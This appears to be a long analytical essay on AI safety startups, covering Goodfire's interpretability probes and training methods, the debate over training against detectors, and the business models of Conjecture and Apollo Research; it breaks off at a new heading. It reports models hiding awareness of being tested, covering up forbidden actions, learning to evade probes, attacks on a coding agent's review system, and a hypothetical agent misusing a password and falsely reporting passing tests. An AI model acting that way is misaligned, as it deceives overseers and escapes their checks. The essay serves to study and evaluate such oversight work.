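Goodfire is no longer the only startup selling interpretability. Resect AI raised $25 million in 2026, so investors evidently see room for a second seller, although the funding is weak evidence of how many customers there are.

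### Filtering personal data for Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese company that runs online shops and other services, began working with Goodfire in 2024. It wanted to keep customers' personal information from reaching the companies that supply its AI models, according to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the design and performance of a classifier that marks each token in a message as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The researchers trained it on artificial messages in English and Japanese, because training on real ones would have meant using the data that Rakuten wanted to protect. They passed the artificial messages through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded the activations at layer 12, converted them into the strengths of 32,768 features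 and trained the classifier on those strengths.

When the researchers asked Llama directly to find the personal data, it scored 51% on F1, a measure that combines the share of personal data found with the share of detections that are correct. The SAE probe scored 96% using the same model. Larger models did about as well as the probe when asked directly, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. The SAE probe also held up better than ordinary probes when the researchers moved from artificial messages to Rakuten's real ones.

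But the researchers also tested a cheaper option, fine-tuning a much smaller language model, DeBERTa, for the same task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover an item exactly, and beat it when covering half the item was enough. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice for some customers. Its main argument for probes is that a customer can keep adding them to the same model at almost no extra cost, whereas a fine-tuned model has to be retrained or supplemented with a second model.

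How much this saves depends on the number of checks. Suppose a small fine-tuned model costs a tenth as much to run as Llama, to take a hypothetical figure. Ten such models, each doing one check, would cost the same as Llama with ten probes, so the probes would be cheaper only with more than ten checks. A company that only wants to remove phone numbers and addresses would spend less with the small model.

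Rakuten deployed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, and Goodfire calls this the first known business use of SAEs in a guardrail. The probes read the activations of Llama, which runs alongside the model that answers the customer. A business that rents a closed model can therefore use this method, but only to filter text. The probes can't show why the main model gave a particular answer or whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

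### Comparisons with simple baselines

Goodfire was surprised that the SAE probes beat ordinary ones at all, because most earlier research had found the opposite. Subhash Kantamneni, Josh Engels and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that researchers had judged autoencoders mostly by how accurately they copy activations, and should instead test them against other methods on real tasks. Kantamneni and Engels had first published a hopeful blog post about SAE probes. After more tests, they changed its title and added that the probes are "not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit". Logistic regression on raw activations performed just as well, even in the examples that had excited them most.

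In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that such tests can't settle whether an autoencoder has found a model's real concepts, since even a perfect one might not produce better classifiers. That is a reasonable defence of autoencoders as a research tool, but a customer buying a classifier only needs to know how well it works and what it costs.

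Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differed from those of earlier studies. Rakuten's real messages may have differed more from the training data than the test data did in those studies, many were in Japanese, which Llama handles less well, and the autoencoder had fewer features than most. On artificial data in English only, the SAE probes did not beat ordinary ones. An English-speaking bank with good training data therefore has little reason to pay for an autoencoder, though it might still want an ordinary probe.

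### What an Alzheimer's model had learned

Interpretability has fewer cheap substitutes when the customer wants to learn what a model has discovered. McGrath had already worked on a project that extracted new chess concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, was an early Goodfire partner. Its co-founder Patrick Hsu credits Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from Evo 2, the institute's DNA model.

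The best-documented medical case comes from Prima Mente, a company whose model Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of genetic data, according to the trade publication GEN. The data included methylation, chemical marks on DNA that differ between cell types, so the model could have relied on a huge number of signals. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* explains that Prima Mente needed to narrow these down before it could test specific signals in experiments and work towards regulatory approval.

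Goodfire found that the lengths of the DNA fragments were an important signal and tested this by training a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone. That model reached an AUROC of 0.78, which means it scores a random patient higher than a random healthy person 78% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

The result is useful because scientists can test fragment length directly, without trusting a model with 7 billion parameters. But it was only a pilot study, and an AUROC of 0.78 is well below what doctors would want for a diagnosis. Cancer researchers already studied fragment lengths, so someone might have thought of testing them without looking inside Pleiades. Still, the model narrowed the search, which could save a company hoping to sell a medical test far more than Rakuten saves by using a cheaper filter.

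### The argument over "clean" networks

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the computing units of a network, seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped develop this view, argued that it was mostly wrong.

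In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, an early image model that was the source of much of the evidence for superposition. Researchers had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He blames the original confusion on design flaws and weak research tools.

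For language models, he gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, he estimates that about 90% of these outputs have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began with one idea and gradually extended to others connected to it. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He warns that the percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job.

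The essay attracted wide attention, including from Altman, who was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was considering buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Some researchers were less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall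 outlook much.

Goodfire published more evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a newer Qwen model that activates only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of those activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using the descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was easy, however, because the comparison was with random text.

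Researchers outside Goodfire have found support for both sides. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written during a fellowship at Anthropic, reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. It also reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's test of weak activations to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

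Cammarata and Hilton could therefore both be right. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer for each token. At that rate, a 100-token reply from a 40-layer model would involve 1.28 million neuron activations. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, someone would still have to work out how the activations combined to produce the reply. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations matter, and this is probably the main question for a customer trying to find out why an agent deleted a file.

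### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known group trying to explain neural networks completely. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for practical tools had become more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

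One reason for the urgency is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also has to investigate its models' misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted.

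Cheaper methods, such as an automated judge that reads only a model's answers, can't replace interpretability for detecting what the model never writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for this. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recreated activation is close to the original. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

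The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now uses tools that turn activations into text to monitor its deployed models, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

This shift could help Goodfire, because what the labs now want is closer to its probes and monitors than to a complete theory of neural networks. But the labs can also build such tools themselves, and may give them away. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished versions of the tool for popular open models, the same kind of model that Goodfire's business customers can use.

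## Goodfire's use of interpretability in training, and the objections

If a probe can detect when a model is making something up, a developer could also use the probe to train the model to stop. Goodfire calls this kind of training intentional design. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, explained the idea in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on 5 February 2026, the day the company announced its Series B. Some safety researchers objected because they wanted to keep interpretability as an independent check on finished models.

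### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath's example is a set of arithmetic problems solved in pirate-speak. A model trained on them gets better at arithmetic, but it also learns to talk like a pirate.

Each training example pushes the model's activations in some direction. Goodfire scores each feature of a sparse autoencoder by measuring how much of the push lies along that feature, multiplying by the feature's strength, and averaging over the tokens. Suppose the push is (0.2, 0.6), an "arithmetic" feature adds (1, 0), a "pirate" feature adds (0, 1), and both have a strength of 1. The scores are 0.2 and 0.6, so this example pushes the model three times as hard towards pirate-speak as towards arithmetic.

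McGrath says that deleting the pirate part of the push fails, because the examples still reward pirate-speak and the model finds another way to represent it. He calls this approach "fighting backprop". Backprop, or backpropagation, is the calculation that works out how each example should change the model. Goodfire instead looks for methods that remove the training pressure to learn the unwanted behaviour. One of its inspirations, preventative steering, adds the unwanted pattern to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the pattern is already present during training, the model gains little by learning it.

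McGrath admits that a developer could fix the pirate problem by writing better examples. His larger hope is that a language model given a set of written principles could review every training example and select which lessons to keep. Models do learn lessons that nobody intended, some of them dangerous. But so far Goodfire's techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

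In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler form of the idea at Goodfire. They wanted Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, first identified the factual claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to label each one as supported or false. The researchers then trained one probe on Gemma's activations to find claims and another to predict which were false. When the second probe flags a claim as likely false, the software shows it to Gemma again in a separate conversation, and Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Gemini also graded examples of these responses, and the researchers trained two more probes to reproduce its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.

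These last two probes supplied the training signal. The reward for a response was

legibility × relevance × probe score,

where the original Gemma judged the first two by reading the text. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers also adjusted the reward to keep a ratio of about 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model in training. That model could therefore raise its reward only by changing its text, because changes to its own activations alone didn't affect the probes.

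The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but the trained model alone made only 10% fewer. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The 58% also depends on generating 32 responses to each suspect claim and using the probes to choose among them. An untrained Gemma with the same monitor and inserted corrections made roughly 30% fewer false claims. Goodfire said in its funding announcement that "interpretability-informed training" had halved hallucinations, which overstates the training's effect.

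The researchers checked for several ways the result could mislead. A model can reduce its false claims by making fewer claims overall, but the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 before training. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final results, so any systematic error it made would affect both, though the researchers also audited its work by hand.

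The method is also cheap. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064.

### Whether the probes still worked

After training, the monitoring probes caught 56% of the model's false claims when the software inserted corrections, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Without inserted corrections, the figures were 61% and 88%. The probes were still useful, but they were less likely to fail because nobody had trained the model to score well on them.

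The reward probes are a better test. Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, and the probes were just as good at picking successful corrections and retractions. This check used a single training run.

The result is encouraging, but using a frozen copy makes it easier to achieve. Developers have long trained models with reward models, which are separate networks that score responses. A probe on a frozen copy is a reward model that takes little compute, and the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if the probe read the activations of the model being trained. Prasad and colleagues say that more training might eventually break the probes.

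### Training against a detector

Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. The argument against it has five steps:

1. A detector measures a sign of bad behaviour, such as a pattern in the activations, and not the behaviour itself.
2. Training against the detector rewards any change that lowers its reading.
3. The reading can fall because the behaviour has stopped, or because the behaviour continues in a form that the detector misses.
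4. In the second case, the developer sees a clean reading from a model that is still dangerous.
5. Other detectors may miss the behaviour for the same reason, which would leave the developer with no independent check.

In a hypothetical example, a model lies in 100 of 1,000 answers and a detector catches 90 of the lies. After the model is trained against the detector, the detector flags only nine answers. That result could mean either that the model now lies ten times and the detector still catches 90% of its lies, or that the model still lies 100 times and the detector catches only 9%.

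Developers face the same problem when they train on a model's answers, but they can still inspect its written reasoning or its activations. A critic made this point in the comments on *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, Neel Nanda's February 2026 defence of the research. If developers also train on the activations, they have nothing further back to inspect. Dario Amodei, whose company has invested in Goodfire, had proposed reserving interpretability for testing finished models.

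The first two steps are hard to dispute. Most of the disagreement is about how often training hides a behaviour instead of removing it, and whether other detectors would fail too.

### The replies

McGrath accepts that a naive version of probe training would fail in this way. His first answer is the frozen copy, and his second is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Tools used in training have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a developer has time for a slow and thorough examination before release. He concedes that the two sets might share assumptions about how models represent concepts, and so share blind spots. He also calls every solution of this kind hypothetical until someone has tested it extensively.

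Nanda thinks an intervention doesn't have to be unbreakable. Training tends to produce whatever is easiest to learn, so fooling the detector only has to be harder to learn than the desired behaviour. He worries more about methods that retrain the probe every hundred steps or so, because they keep pushing the model to become unreadable. He also doubts that researchers have much to lose yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

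He expected frontier labs to find the technique too awkward to adopt soon. A commenter replied that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days' work. Another predicted that labs would adopt any useful method unless someone had already proved it harmful, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. This seems to me the critics' best point about Goodfire in particular, because a company selling the method would make adoption easier.

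### Experiments on when detectors survive

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a study from outside Goodfire, found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. Training was safest when the detector was very accurate and a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest original.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained models against probes for toxic language and measured how much accuracy the probes lost. Training against several probes at once brought little practical benefit. Fitting new probes after training restored high accuracy, which suggests the activations still contained information about toxic language.

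*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result for harmfulness and dishonesty in three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers kept updating the detectors during training, the practice that worried Nanda. New linear probes could still detect both properties afterwards, even when training used a more complex detector.

These results weaken the claim that training against a probe always ruins interpretability. But a new probe needs labelled examples, which are easy to produce for toxic text and unavailable for an aim that a model successfully conceals. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, where a failure would matter most.

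### What Goodfire's staff and critics said

In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* (December 2024), McGrath named auditing and red-teaming among the most promising uses of the company's technology. An early Goodfire home page, *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*, gave the mission as solving "the technical alignment problem for powerful AI systems". A later company page says the mission is "to build the next generation of safe and powerful AI". The new wording covers helping to make models as well as inspecting them.

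After the Series B, *themanxloiner's shortform* on the forum LessWrong asked whether the funding was a big deal. One critic replied that Goodfire's whole value now lay in using interpretability to measure bad behaviour and training against the measurement. McGrath answered that training was only one of the company's several directions and not crucial to its profits. He said he would endorse the technique in a frontier training run only if someone found a strong solution to the problem of separate training and testing tools. He also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence.

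McGrath thought frontier labs were "terrible customers" because there are very few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any could learn the method and then do without Goodfire. But he wouldn't rule out selling to them, partly because he considered monitoring tools almost certainly harmless. The critic expected a lab to buy the company instead, and couldn't see where else investors expected their profits to come from. Nanda suggested scientific discoveries, or customers who train their own models, and thought some investors might be making a speculative bet.

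The critic also said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath declined to discuss details but said the company's default paperwork no longer included such terms. Agreements like these make it harder to learn what staff thought of the new direction.

Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* reports that Liv Gorton, a founding research scientist, left in early 2026. It says the campaigner Holly Elmore publicly speculated that the departure was "for reasons of conscience", but this was not Gorton's own account. The same page mentions third-hand reports that Goodfire's leaders pitched interpretability to investors as a way to make models more capable, but these are too indirect to carry much weight.

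### Mission drift, research judgement or product decision

The idea predates Goodfire's Series B in February. *On optimism for interpretability*, a July 2025 essay by its chief executive, Eric Ho, already had a section on editing and intentional design. The funding may have paid for more of this work. Goodfire has also kept publishing basic research that a company interested only in sales might have dropped, including Cammarata's essay on neurons.

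Using interpretability in training also had a commercial case. In an interview with Latent Space, Goodfire staff presented it as a way to customise models with less guesswork. Businesses that fine-tune open models could buy that service without involving a frontier lab.

Some later work avoids most of the objection. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Correcting a bad example doesn't reward the model for going unflagged by the detectors, so it creates much less pressure to evade them.

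OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, much as the critic had predicted, and Goodfire refused. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire thought it could be "more valuable" without being bought, which could refer to its usefulness or its price. Its work inside OpenAI is mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Using detectors to monitor a training run leaves them independent, unless their readings are also used as a reward.

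So far the evidence fits mission drift less well than it fits a research judgement that also produced a promising product. Sales records would show how much the product mattered. If customers mostly buy monitoring and scientific analysis while Goodfire keeps spending on training methods, research interest is the more likely motive. It would be evidence of drift if Goodfire sold detector-based rewards to a frontier lab before meeting McGrath's condition, or withheld an experiment in which the detectors failed. Goodfire has promised to publish findings from its work at OpenAI as the work proceeds, so outsiders may be able to check at least part of this.

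## Conjecture and Apollo Research, two alignment labs that sell products

In 2023, before he founded Goodfire, Eric Ho posted a list of ideas for AI safety companies. He argued that venture capital would let such companies grow faster than donations would. Many would have to start with customers' short-term concerns, but he thought this would position them well to address larger dangers later. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, replied that founders first need to make sure their business model increases safety.

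Conjecture and Apollo Research both worked on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and both also tried to sell software. Apollo relied on donations in its first year and became a company in January 2026. Conjecture, a London lab, had investors from the start and was closing by March 2026.

### Hobbhahn's condition

Hobbhahn gave two examples of how good intentions can go wrong. In one, a lab builds a product solely to fund its safety research. When it has to choose, it puts its best people on the product because the company may not survive without it. In the other, a lab sets out to test the most capable models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. It soon notices that only a few companies make such models, while many businesses would pay for tests of their ordinary applications.

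A lab that funds its research by selling a product can need most of its staff to work on that product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each employee costs $200,000 a year and each person on the product team brings in $250,000. Four product employees then pay for one researcher, so a self-supporting lab of 20 people would have 16 working on the product. Investors can cover a shortfall for a while, but usually because they expect the product to grow.

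Hobbhahn also feared that each step would look reasonable. A founder can always argue that more revenue now will pay for more safety work later, and sometimes that is true. But meanwhile the lab hires people who only want to ship software and takes money from investors who only care about the product, which makes it hard to turn back. He concluded that profitable safety work is possible but hard, because profit and safety have to stay compatible when money is short, staff have to be willing to push back, and funders have to accept that safety is the real mission.

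Another participant objected that safety research always goes better without worries about profit if somebody else pays for it, but donors were turning many projects down. For some researchers, the alternative to a company was a day job. Conjecture's history gives this objection some support.

### Conjecture starts with investors

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture in April 2022. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a research group that built and released open language models. The announcement, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, listed investors including Sam Bankman-Fried, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, GitHub's former chief executive Nat Friedman, and the Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. CyberDB's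 *Conjecture*, a vendor listing, puts the total at $25 million but gives no source.

Conjecture's first research agenda covered new ways of reasoning about language models, interpretability that would work on large models, and the history and philosophy of alignment, according to the Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* page. The best-received result was an essay on "simulators", which treats a language model as something that can imitate many different characters or processes, depending on the prompt, rather than as a single agent with its own aims. Its interpretability researchers also published early work on sparse autoencoders, the method that Goodfire later used for Rakuten.

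Conjecture kept some of its research secret. It kept its projects separate under a policy on "infohazards", meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread, and only Leahy could see every project.

In November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues wrote in *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* that they had put too much effort into the simulators essay, which experienced researchers hadn't found helpful. One reader, Ben Pace, praised them for distinguishing between work they liked and progress on alignment.

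Conjecture then changed its agenda to cognitive emulation. Its paper *Cognitive Emulation* describes the goal as an AI system that follows the same reasoning processes as people, so that a person can check how it reached an answer. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change. In early 2023, Conjecture released its first product, a transcription service called Verbalize. By that summer, about a third of its roughly 22 employees were working on products.

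### The 2023 critique and Conjecture's reply

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many safety researchers and donors discuss their work. They had shown the company a draft. Conjecture called it a hit piece and declined to answer line by line, but its general reply addressed several of the points.

| The critics' claim | Conjecture's reply |
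|---|---|
| The research was weak, and its authors stated speculative ideas too confidently. | Its output had been weak, as it had already admitted in public, but the critics ignored its current direction. |
| Leahy and the company presented themselves differently to investors, donors and officials. | The critics cited private conversations with too little detail for anyone to answer. |
| Through EleutherAI, Leahy had added to the race to build powerful AI. | The leading labs drive the race because they want superintelligence, so critics should oppose them. |
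| Leahy had overstated a 2019 student project and changed his mind about releasing models. | He had admitted the mistake publicly, and the critics themselves found his case for releasing models plausible. |
| The company grew too fast for its results. | No specific reply. |
| It had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. | No specific reply. |
| It took criticism badly and seldom engaged with outside researchers. | It would debate anyone, though it sometimes refused private debates because it wanted its views on record. |
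| Most alignment researchers should work elsewhere, and donors should hold back until the company changed. | A disagreement about strategy was turning into an attack on its reputation. |

Conjecture also complained that most of the material came from confidential discussions with grantmakers in August 2022. The critics answered that more than 90% came from public information and their own impressions. They softened their critique's tone and made it clearer that Leahy had admitted the 2019 mistake, but kept their main conclusions.

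The claims about Leahy's honesty are the hardest to judge because the critics' sources wanted to stay anonymous. One claim was that he told investors the company was very interested in products when its real focus was safety. A commenter who had asked current and former employees heard the opposite, that Leahy had told investors directly that he wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction. The commenter said he couldn't tell which account was right. The dispute was about Hobbhahn's last requirement, that funders know and accept what they are paying for.

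The criticism of Conjecture's structure doesn't depend on anyone's character. As the critics understood it, the founders held most of the votes, investors owned about a third of the company, and nothing else protected its purpose. They suggested "springing governance", in which voting control passes to an independent board once the company reaches a certain value or very powerful AI seems close. The founders and investors would keep their financial stakes. Conjecture gave no specific answer, which is a pity because this was the easiest criticism to address.

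The critics also predicted that if Conjecture found a good product, a competitor could copy it using a better model rented from a frontier lab. Conjecture would then have to train large models itself, which would add to the AI race, or rent them from the companies it opposed.

### Conjecture's later products

Conjecture increasingly focused on selling its second agenda. Its applications team turned research into tools and worked directly with large businesses to install them. Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture: 2 Years*, described a "professional company 20 strong" that had built language models and advised politicians. Built In's company profile, *Conjecture*, lists 17 employees and says the company offers businesses AI that will "supercharge efficiency and productivity", a pitch common to almost all AI vendors.

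In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour set out Conjecture's plan for 2025 and beyond in *Conjecture: A Roadmap for Cognitive Software*. The product was Tactics, a tool for writing software in which a language model does some of the work and a person can review every step. Conjecture demonstrated it in *Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics* by copying a popular browser game. The tool was still in alpha testing, and its makers admitted that the documentation was "a bit iffy". Conjecture has also advertised for new partners for Tactics, which suggests that it didn't have enough.

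In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had already been advising, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

Verbalize fails Hobbhahn's test because selling more transcriptions doesn't make any AI system safer. The product could help only by earning money, and it took engineers' time away from research. The critics thought it was no more capable than free software.

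Cognitive emulation looks much better in theory, because the product was the safety idea. A business that replaced an inscrutable model with one it could check would have been a little safer, and Conjecture would have learned whether the idea worked. The problem was probably demand, as few customers seem to have wanted a different way of building software. They could already rent very capable models, and those worried about the risks could add a filter from a company such as Lakera.

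The critics' worst prediction, that Conjecture would become a rival to the frontier labs, didn't come true. It is also unclear whether investors pulled it away from research. According to the critics, Conjecture had tried to raise a large round from people sympathetic to alignment, mostly failed, and only then focused on ordinary venture capital. Its research agenda changed at about the same time, for reasons the founders had explained. A more patient donor might have kept the interpretability team together, but most of the donors who had looked at the work had declined to fund it.

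### Apollo starts with donations

Apollo Research began in May 2023 with money from the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy and others, according to Luthien, another AI safety company. It first operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that receives donations for a project and handles its legal and financial affairs. Apollo spent its first years testing models for scheming, or secretly pursuing aims that their developers don't share.

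Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January 2026 that it was leaving its sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, like Goodfire. Its two main reasons were that demand for its research and evaluations was outgrowing what a nonprofit could meet, and that it expected safety for frontier AI to become a large market it could help shape. Apollo said it had been open with foundations about this possibility since 2023.

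Donors had funded Apollo's early research, so giving the results to the new company for free would have passed a charitable asset to its investors. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is supposed to spend its remaining funds on related work, though Apollo hadn't settled the details when it made the announcement.

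The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to take, but it did not disclose the amount or each investor's share of the company in its announcement. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", a protection that the legal form doesn't provide. These directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the first of these seats. Apollo lists David Duvenaud, Yan-David Erlich and Owain Evans as advisers.

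A mission director holds one of the three votes on Apollo's current board. That share falls to one in four and then one in five as the board grows, and returns to one in three when a second mission director takes the sixth seat. If ordinary majority voting applies, the other directors can always outvote the mission directors. A mission director can still see the company's plans, object early and resign publicly, and an objection or resignation would embarrass a company whose business depends on trust. Apollo says it is working on further protections.

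Luthien, which cites Apollo as a reference for its structure, relies more on its founders. Their shares carry seven votes each, so if every other share carries one, the founders control the company as long as they own more than an eighth of it. Luthien's charter also allows an independent mission director, but the company has put off appointing one. Founders' votes are a stronger defence against investors than one board seat in three, but they offer no protection if the founders change their minds.

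### Watcher and the work for labs

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which write and run software by themselves. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes its two parts. Watcher Live checks an agent's actions in real time and can block an action or steer the agent back to its task. Watcher Analyze lets a company search through current and past runs, study failures and set up alerts. Apollo compares Watcher to the software companies use to manage employees' laptops and detect intruders on them. The customer's security team sets firm limits, and its engineers adjust the rest.

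Suppose an engineer at the invented bank asks an agent to repair a program that keeps failing a test. The agent finds a password it wasn't supposed to use and tries to copy it into a file. Watcher Live could block the copy. Later the agent reports that the program now passes, although it never ran the test. This false report breaks no rule, so the bank may discover it only by using Watcher Analyze to compare the report with the agent's actions.

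Apollo Research's Watcher is closer to alignment work than most guardrails because it is meant to check an agent's honesty. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* lists the failures it should catch, which include security problems, deception, overclaiming, attempts to subvert oversight and acting beyond the assigned task. Lakera's successor at Check Point also looks for agents that stray from their tasks, but it grew out of filtering attacks, while Watcher grew out of Apollo's research on scheming. Apollo's May update gave no figures for how many failures Watcher catches or how often it interrupts harmless work, so buyers can't yet compare it with the guardrails that researchers have tested.

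Apollo also works directly for the labs. After a pilot with Anthropic, it ran one with OpenAI in September 2026, described in Apollo's *Reducing the risk*. Its researchers attacked the automatic review system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and are now helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses they found. Building Watcher takes the same skills, because a monitor's builders have to know how an agent's bad action could get past it. Apollo hasn't said what labs pay for such work. It is now moving from this kind of testing to embedded assessments, including its pilot inside OpenAI.

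### Apollo by Hobbhahn's own standard

Apollo argues that Watcher would be worth building even if it didn't pay for research. Hobbhahn warned in 2023 about products that exist only for that purpose. Apollo's monitoring team has a research group that designs monitors and a product group that uses them on real agents. The failures the product group finds help the researchers improve the next version. Apollo also plans to publish what it learns so that labs can improve their own monitors. If this works, sales of Watcher will do some good even when they earn nothing, unlike sales of Verbalize.

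Apollo's research agenda hasn't moved towards what sells best, either. Apollo now gives evaluations of today's models lower priority than what it calls the science of scheming, which a bank wouldn't pay for and which might produce results a lab doesn't like. It wants to know whether future models will have bad aims by default, and whether training against such aims will fail. In particular, it is studying whether training models on longer tasks makes these problems worse.

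But the plan for Watcher creates the temptation in Hobbhahn's second example. Apollo is starting with companies that build or use the most advanced agents, and then intends to adapt its tools for a broader market. Those customers will mostly notice leaked passwords and deleted files. They won't complain about a model that successfully deceives its overseers, because they won't know it happened. When a large customer wants fewer false alarms about passwords and the scheming detector needs the same engineers, Apollo will have to choose, and its contract with the customer will be a reason to put the customer's request first.

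Separate teams offer some protection, and so does philanthropic funding while it lasts. Apollo says its investors understand and support its mission, but Conjecture's defenders said much the same about Conjecture's investors. Such support is also easy to give in a company's first year. Apollo has been a company for less than eleven months and hasn't yet had to make public budget cuts.

### Elicit leaves Ought

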